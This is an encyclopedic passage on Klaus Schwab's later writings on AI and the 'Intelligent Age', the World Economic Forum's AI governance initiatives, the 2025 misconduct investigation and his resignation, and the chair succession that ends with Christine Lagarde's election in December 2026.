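Schwab returned to governance in *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, which he published with Nicholas Davis in January 2018. The book covers twelve groups of technologies, one of them AI and robotics, and sets out four principles. Leaders should look at whole systems instead of single inventions, use technology to give people more choices, plan its effects deliberately, and build values in from the start. The book is more definite on the last principle than its predecessor, because Schwab and Davis ask engineers and companies to settle ethical questions during design, before a product can do harm.

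By September 2024, Schwab was calling the era the "Intelligent Age". In the World Economic Forum's *The Intelligent Age* (2024), an essay he wrote while still chair, he says he coined "the Fourth Industrial Revolution" in 2016, although others had used the phrase since 1940. He now sees a "societal revolution" driven by AI, quantum computing and blockchain. The Forum made "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age" the theme of its January 2025 Davos meeting. That month, Schwab wrote in TIME that AI was the "linchpin" of the change, a general-purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine.

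In 2016 Schwab treated AI as one of many fields in the Fourth Industrial Revolution. He now puts it at the centre, which brings him closer to the critics who doubted that a fusion of fields made the period distinct.

His advice to governments has become more urgent. In 2016 he wrote that they did not necessarily need "more or faster policy-making". In the 2024 essay he says policymakers "must work quickly to establish regulations" for AI, quantum computing and blockchain. He also asks for international frameworks in which poorer countries have a voice, education for jobs that do not yet exist, and safety nets for workers who have to change jobs. "Automation is set to displace millions of workers," he writes, though he still expects it to create new opportunities. He is also concerned about how much energy AI computing uses, and wants countries to balance this with renewable power.

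Schwab's main text for companies is *The End of Business as Usual* (Schwab, 2025), published in October 2025, six months after he left the Forum's board. He had expected machines mostly to enhance human work, but here he says this depends on what companies pursue: "If businesses pursue only efficiency, they will replace people." He thinks companies that look for purpose and new ideas will make their workers more capable instead. He asks executives to give up their obsession with short-term profit and to put resilience, inclusion and human dignity first.

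This has the same gap as the 1973 Davos Manifesto, which had no rule for resolving conflicts between a company's interests. A firm that keeps its staff may lose customers to a cheaper rival that replaces its workers, so executives are not entirely free to choose. Regulation or taxes could change which choice is more profitable, but Schwab proposes neither in this essay.

He published it on the day he launched the Schwab Academy, a publishing and learning venture. The Schwab Academy (2025) promised in its launch posts a series on how business, education and culture must change to stay human. The first volume was Schwab's *Thriving and Leading in the Intelligent Age* (2025), a guide to leadership. The Academy's own press published the third, Schwab's *Restoring Truth and Trust* (2026), in January 2026. The series also includes a book on longevity and retirement, and Schwab's author page at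 TIME, *Klaus Schwab*, credits him with another, *The Competitive Enterprise in the Intelligent Age*.

*Restoring Truth and Trust* deals with social division and distrust rather than unemployment. According to the chapter list in TuneIn's audiobook listing (2026), Schwab begins with the transition out of the industrial age, then covers polarisation, the loss of a "shared reality" and declining trust in institutions, and ends with a case for stakeholder capitalism. In a message on X reported by Firstpost, he argued that the big global problems cannot be solved until truth and trust are restored. The 2016 book had already raised a smaller worry of this kind, that social media could narrow the news people see. By 2024 he was also asking how AI systems that select and write content would affect bias and misinformation.

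Schwab's other 2026 statements are broader. In February he said that the Intelligent Age is built on AI as the industrial age was built on coal, oil and electricity (Republic World, *Has intelligence replaced energy as primary source of power?*, 2026). Since AI runs on electricity, this makes sense only as a claim about where economic advantage comes from. In May he told an audience at the University of Johannesburg that AI is replacing human cognitive capabilities and that universities should put skill in using technology ahead of teaching knowledge. This account comes from *The intelligent age is replacing our cognitive capabilities with AI* (2026), published by The Sociable, an outlet hostile to the Forum. If it is fair, he has gone well beyond his 2016 talk of "enhanced cognitive power".

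Schwab now regularly discusses universities. He called for their reinvention in an April essay for TIME, and ETH Ambassadors' *Beyond the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2026) reports that he discussed them again at a lecture event at ETH Zurich, along with leadership and an "AI paradox".

Schwab warns in the 2024 essay that delegating decisions to algorithms could deepen social divisions if their designers neglect fairness, and in the October 2025 essay that intelligent systems could "amplify humanity or diminish it". Both dangers come from how people design and use AI. In these essays, he does not discuss AI systems that escape human control or act against their operators' wishes, or return to the question he quoted from Hawking in 2016 of whether people will be able to control AI at all.

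### What the Forum built

The Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution opened in San Francisco in March 2017. Its staff put Schwab's idea of agile governance into practice by working with governments and companies to draft and test rules for new technologies. In one early project, Rwanda adopted drone regulations in 2018 that set safety standards for flights without prescribing the equipment. In another, the centre worked with the British government to develop guidelines for governments buying AI systems, which it published in 2020. Partner governments opened affiliated centres, starting with Japan and India in 2018.

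The Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It brought together AI developers, other companies, governments, academics and civil society groups. Its three working groups covered safe systems, responsible use in industry, and regulation, and each published a paper in January 2024. The safety paper, the *Presidio AI Framework*, follows a generative model from data collection to everyday use and recommends safeguards at each stage, applied as early as possible. The paper is more technical than anything in Schwab's essays, and the Alliance's members and the Forum's staff wrote it, so it does not necessarily represent his personal view.

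Both bodies date from Schwab's time as chair, but their current status is less clear. The World Economic Forum's description of its Fourth Industrial Revolution work, now shown beside his 2024 essay, cites a Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation but not the San Francisco centre. The Forum has kept publishing on AI since he left. The page for its *Leaders for European Growth and Competitiveness First Edition* lists 2026 work on AI sovereignty and on telecom companies' role in AI, but does not credit any of it to the Alliance.

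## The 2025 resignation, the investigation and the succession

Schwab resigned as chair in April 2025, nearly two years earlier than he had planned. An anonymous letter had accused him and his wife Hilde of misconduct, and a committee of the Board of Trustees had ordered an investigation. In August the Board announced that it had found no evidence of "material wrongdoing" by Schwab. It did not publish the law firm's report behind that conclusion, and two newspapers have since given very different accounts of what the lawyers found.

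### From the workplace claims to the resignation

In May 2024 Schwab announced that he would give up his executive role and stay on as non-executive chair. On 29 June the Wall Street Journal published claims that women and Black employees had suffered discrimination at the Forum under his leadership, and that his own remarks had made some women uncomfortable. Schwab denied the claims. The Forum called them false and said he had never made sexual advances to an employee.

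The trustees brought in the American law firm Covington & Burling. The Zurich firm Homburger also worked on this first inquiry, according to *The Rebecca-Plot* (Schütz, 2025), an openly pro-Schwab article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz. In March 2025 the Forum said the lawyers had found no legal violations and had not substantiated the allegations against Schwab. Schütz writes that, for fear of leaks, neither Schwab nor the full Board received the lawyers' report.

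On 1 April 2025 Schwab emailed the trustees that he would "start the process of stepping down". He envisaged a gradual handover until January 2027, according to a Financial Times article reprinted by Swissinfo as *Downfall in Davos*. A later Financial Times article, reprinted by Swissinfo as *The Davos set in decline*, reports that he gave the trustees no date and then went to Frankfurt to discuss the succession with Christine Lagarde, a trustee and the president of the European Central Bank.

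The trustees received the whistleblower letter by email early on Wednesday 16 April, from a sender called "Rebecca". The writers said they were current and former employees and threatened to go public unless Schwab resigned by 23 April. The next afternoon Thomas Buberl, who headed the insurer Axa and the Board's audit and risk committee, told the trustees that Homburger would investigate. On Friday 18 April Schwab asked him to withdraw the investigation within 24 hours. Buberl refused, and according to Schütz, Schwab sent in his resignation on Saturday evening.

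At a meeting on Sunday 20 April, the Board took note of the resignation, endorsed the investigation and appointed its vice-chair, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, as interim chair. The World Economic Forum (2025) announced the change on Monday 21 April with a short statement from Schwab, who said he had decided to leave the chair and the Board immediately as he entered his "88th year". He gave no other reason, and the Forum did not mention the letter or the investigation. SAN's *Whistleblower accuses World Economic Forum founder Schwab of misconduct* reports that the Forum confirmed the investigation on 22 April, after the Wall Street Journal had obtained the letter.

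Schwab's age does not explain the timing. He had turned 87 two days before the email of 1 April, when he still expected a slow handover. The letter's authors demanded his resignation, and he resigned within four days, knowing that an investigation was starting. It is reasonable to infer that the letter brought his departure forward, but accounts differ on who pushed him:

- The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Arab News, reported that Schwab had threatened to sue if trustees pursued an investigation, and that he chose to resign when they went ahead.
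- The Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), a Swiss newspaper, reported that the trustees unanimously demanded his resignation after learning of alleged threats, according to Brussels Signal's *WEF drops founder Klaus Schwab amid allegations of wrongdoing* (2025).
- Schütz writes that two trustees talked Schwab into leaving early to protect his life's work. He also says the supposed threat was a criminal complaint against the letter's authors, not against the Board.

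The Forum said the Board "took note" of the resignation, which suggests that Schwab had resigned before the trustees voted on the investigation. They could still have pressured him to resign beforehand.

### What the letter's authors alleged

Many of the allegations concerned money and property. The Wall Street Journal reported claims that Schwab had asked junior employees to withdraw thousands of dollars from cash machines for him and had used Forum funds for massages in hotel rooms, and that Hilde Schwab had arranged "token" meetings so that the Forum would pay for luxury holidays. The Financial Times also reported a claim that the couple restricted staff access to Villa Mundi, a Geneva house that the Forum had bought and renovated.

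The letter also accused Schwab of planning to keep royalties, which it put at 1.5 million Swiss francs, from books that the Forum had paid to produce. He replied that authors at universities and think-tanks keep their fees, and that his books had contributed to the Forum's intellectual leadership. A person familiar with the arrangements told the Financial Times that the Forum had paid for a ghostwriter, but that Schwab was fully engaged in developing the arguments. Schwab had credited the Forum's staff with helping on the 2016 book. The newspaper does not say which books the accusation covered.

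Schwab said in his defence that he had reimbursed the Forum for any private use of its resources, that his wife had worked for it unpaid, and that he had never collected a 5 million franc bonus negotiated in 1999. Swissinfo quotes a former senior employee who thought he cared about prestige rather than money. These accounts make it less likely that he set out to enrich himself, but they do not show whether a particular bill was private.

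The whistleblowers raised concerns about Schwab's behaviour towards female employees and said that harassment and discrimination had gone unchecked under him. Schütz objects that the first inquiry had already dealt with much of this.

The remaining major allegation was that Schwab had interfered with the Global Competitiveness Report, the Forum's ranking of national economies, to please certain governments. He acknowledged relaying to the researchers governments' objections about data and methods, but called it an "insult" to describe this as manipulation.

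A family spokesperson denied every allegation. Schwab filed a criminal complaint in Geneva against unknown persons. In June he also brought a civil suit that named the Forum as a counterparty.

### The July leaks

On 20 July, the Swiss newspaper SonntagsZeitung published some of Homburger's preliminary findings while the investigation was still under way. The investigators had questioned about 900,000 francs ($1.12 million) of the Schwabs' expenses, according to Bloomberg's *WEF Spat Heats Up as Schwab Denies Misconduct*.

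Many of the expenses in that figure were first-class flights for Forum business, according to Lazarus (2025), although the article's headline, *World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab and his wife cashed in*, suggests private spending. The investigators' doubt about these flights concerned Hilde Schwab, who had no formal role at the Forum. Trips with little or no apparent connection to the Forum, to places such as Venice, Miami and the Seychelles, came to about $63,000, or some 6% of the total. The investigators also counted 14 hotel massages, about half of which Schwab later paid for. He said he had always told his assistants to bill him for massages, and he promised to repay anything the investigation found to be personal.

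The leaked findings on the rankings were more specific than the letter's allegation. In a 2017 email, Schwab allegedly asked for the competitiveness report to be held back because India's poor score might strain his relationship with its prime minister, Narendra Modi. He also allegedly advised against raising Britain's position, in case Brexit supporters used it. The report still came out, with Britain eighth and India fortieth. In 2022, he allegedly showed a draft to an official from a country that had dropped in the ranking, and advised against publication. That edition never came out, which the Forum attributed to uncertainty caused by the pandemic.

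Schwab said he could refute all the accusations. He accused the Board of breaking an agreement on confidentiality and said he felt "deceived" because he had expected to see a draft and respond to it.

The Board told Fortune that it "strongly condemns the indiscretions" surrounding the investigation and that it alone would assess the results. It neither confirmed nor disputed the figures.

### The Board's conclusion and the lawyers' report

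In the statement that the World Economic Forum (2025) released on 15 August, the trustees attributed the conclusion to the Board, writing that "the Board has concluded" there was no evidence of material wrongdoing by Klaus Schwab. They did not name the law firm or quote its report.

They also used different standards for husband and wife. They found no evidence of "any misconduct" by Hilde Schwab, but for Klaus Schwab they ruled out only "material" wrongdoing, without defining the word. They acknowledged "minor irregularities" that came from "blurred lines" between personal contributions and the Forum's operations, and attributed these to deep commitment rather than bad intent. They said that some employees had expressed dissatisfaction with their treatment, and they regretted that such situations had arisen. They did not say whether the complaints were justified, and they did not mention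 the rankings.

News agencies often dropped the qualifications. Bloomberg's *World Economic Forum Clears Schwab, Names Fink as Co-Chair* (2025) kept the phrase "material wrongdoing", but AFP's *Davos founder Schwab cleared of misconduct by WEF probe* went further than the Board had, reporting that the investigation had found nothing improper in Schwab's conduct.

Homburger's own 37-page report remains unpublished. The Financial Times read parts of it for its October 2025 article. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal described other internal documents, which contained findings the lawyers had presented to the Board between June and August 2025. Statement's *Klaus Schwab Wants to Force His Way Back into the World Economic Forum* and the Brazilian business site NeoFeed summarise the Journal's article.

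| Subject | The Board's statement | Final report, according to the Financial Times | Lawyers' findings, according to the Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | "Minor irregularities" | Just under 5,000 francs of private costs charged to the Forum in error over 13 years | Unreimbursed luxury travel, misuse of funds, private use of company cars |
| Staff | Regret over some employees' dissatisfaction | No proof of mistreatment, but confusing processes and weak management | Systemic bullying and discrimination, including over pregnancy and age |
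| Rankings | No mention | A procedural matter | Interference over Britain's position and a draft shared with an official |

The case that Schwab was cleared rests on the final report. Swissinfo reports that the investigation covered more than 100,000 emails, 65,000 other documents and 86 interviews with 59 current and former staff. The tax consultancy BDO checked 45,000 items of the Schwabs' spending and concluded that the few errors it found were "not concealed". The investigators accepted that the expensive travel had a business purpose. They dismissed the claims of sexual harassment and age discrimination, and found that the Board had approved the purchase and renovation of Villa Mundi. One trustee said some colleagues had expected Schwab to be guilty, "but there was nothing in it".

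Some of these results are less conclusive than they sound. BDO could not determine whether there were more wrongly billed costs. The investigators also could not verify claims about gifts, such as a Russian tea set and Tiffany cufflinks, because the Forum kept no formal inventory.

The way the Board reached the outcome is one reason to doubt it. In the week it received the report, Schwab demanded money and a public acknowledgement that the allegations were false. The settlement that followed included a pension provision and a formal statement clearing him, so the statement of 15 August was partly the product of negotiation with Schwab. The Wall Street Journal put the pension payment at about $7 million, and its sources said that Schwab had asked the Board to withhold some of the most relevant findings. The settlement does not imply guilt, since the trustees also wanted to end his lawsuit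 before the next Davos meeting, but it makes their statement a poor substitute for the report.

The accounts of how staff were treated are the hardest to reconcile. The documents seen by the Wall Street Journal may have contained preliminary findings that Homburger later revised, or the final report may have been milder than the evidence. Only publication could settle which. The two newspapers largely agree on what happened with the rankings. The Financial Times reports that Schwab had wanted a new method, which would have lifted Britain from seventh to second and put India 77th instead of 40th. He went back to the old one, with an annex explaining the change, partly because the results might look arbitrary and partly because he worried that the "Brexit camp" would exploit Britain's rise. Such an intervention can be legal and still compromise a ranking that readers take to be independent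 of politics.

Both newspapers' sources suggest that Schwab was weakly supervised. Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor who monitors corruption, told Allen that the Forum, like world football's governing body, FIFA, depended on one dominant leader. According to Schütz, Schwab had chosen every trustee himself. That might have made the Board reluctant to condemn him, although the same trustees had been willing to investigate him twice.

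### Brabeck-Letmathe's four months

Peter Brabeck-Letmathe led the Forum while Homburger investigated. He was an early supporter of Schwab and had been on the Forum's Board for 30 years. He studied economics in Vienna and ran the food company Nestlé from 1997 to 2008, according to the World Economic Forum's *Peter Brabeck-Letmathe*. He remained Nestlé's chairman after that and became chairman emeritus in 2017. He had also chaired Formula 1.

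As interim chair, he oversaw the investigation while a new committee looked for a permanent successor. Schütz writes that one of his first acts was to tell Schwab by WhatsApp that he could not enter his office or use the Forum's resources during the inquiry. Relations seemed to improve in early summer, when the two sides announced that they were working towards "normalizing" them, but the July leaks ended the improvement.

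Brabeck-Letmathe became interim chair on 20 April, and the Board announced his departure on 15 August. A footnote in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) says his resignation as chair and trustee took effect on 12 August. The Board linked his exit to the end of the investigation and thanked him for his "steady guidance". However, the Financial Times reports that he cited a toxic work environment in a letter to the trustees and the Forum's president. The newspaper does not say whose behaviour he meant. He left immediately after the settlement and was no longer on speaking terms with Schwab, which suggests he may have objected to the deal.

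### The interim co-chairs and Christine Lagarde

On 15 August 2025 the Board elected two of its members as interim co-chairs: Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chair of the drug maker Roche. They proposed a smaller Board with power in fewer hands, but the trustees rejected the idea at an online meeting in June 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026).

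By then the Forum had also lost its president and CEO, Børge Brende, a former Norwegian foreign minister. He resigned in February 2026 over his links to the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, saying he had been unaware of Epstein's criminal background. The co-chairs told the Associated Press (2026) that outside lawyers had found no concerns beyond those already disclosed. Alois Zwinggi, a member of the managing board, took over as interim president and CEO.

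Schwab was back in the news on 6 July 2026, saying that a routine security check had found a hidden listening device in his home office in Geneva. He filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown. *Klaus Schwab says he found a bug in his home office* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody knew who had planted the device or when, though the article wrongly names Brende and Brabeck-Letmathe as the Forum's current leaders. Geneva prosecutors took up the case, according to Bilanz's *Abhörwanze bei Klaus Schwab entdeckt* (2026).

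The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that Schwab had written to trustees seeking an advisory role with a say in choosing the Forum's leaders. The newspaper said he had agreed in the settlement to take no active part again. A representative for Schwab declined to comment to Reuters, Ghosh reports. Schwab may also have had a legal argument. In an NZZ interview excerpted by The Sociable, the interviewer said the Forum's statutes gave its founder the right to appoint a successor. Schwab replied that he had asked the Swiss supervisory authority which rights he still held, and that he did not want a legal dispute.

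The trustees settled on Lagarde, whom Schwab had once chosen as his successor. Schütz writes that she had agreed to succeed him in 2020 but became president of the ECB instead. In August 2026 a majority of the Board backed her in what Bilanz's *WEF* (2026) called a revolt against the leadership. Buberl, who had started the 2025 investigation, left the Board that month without a public explanation, according to Swissinfo's *Axa CEO Thomas Buberl leaves WEF board*.

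On 4 December 2026 the Board voted unanimously to offer Lagarde the chair. Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026) reports that she plans to accept once the ECB's ethics committee has reviewed the offer, though headlines called her "elected". The bank's governing council must also approve it, according to Prokerala's *World Economic Forum board names Christine Lagarde as new chief*. She will leave the ECB on 7 February 2027, nearly nine months early, and expects to start at the Forum in the second half of March. Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reports that Fink and Hoffmann will remain co-chairs until then.
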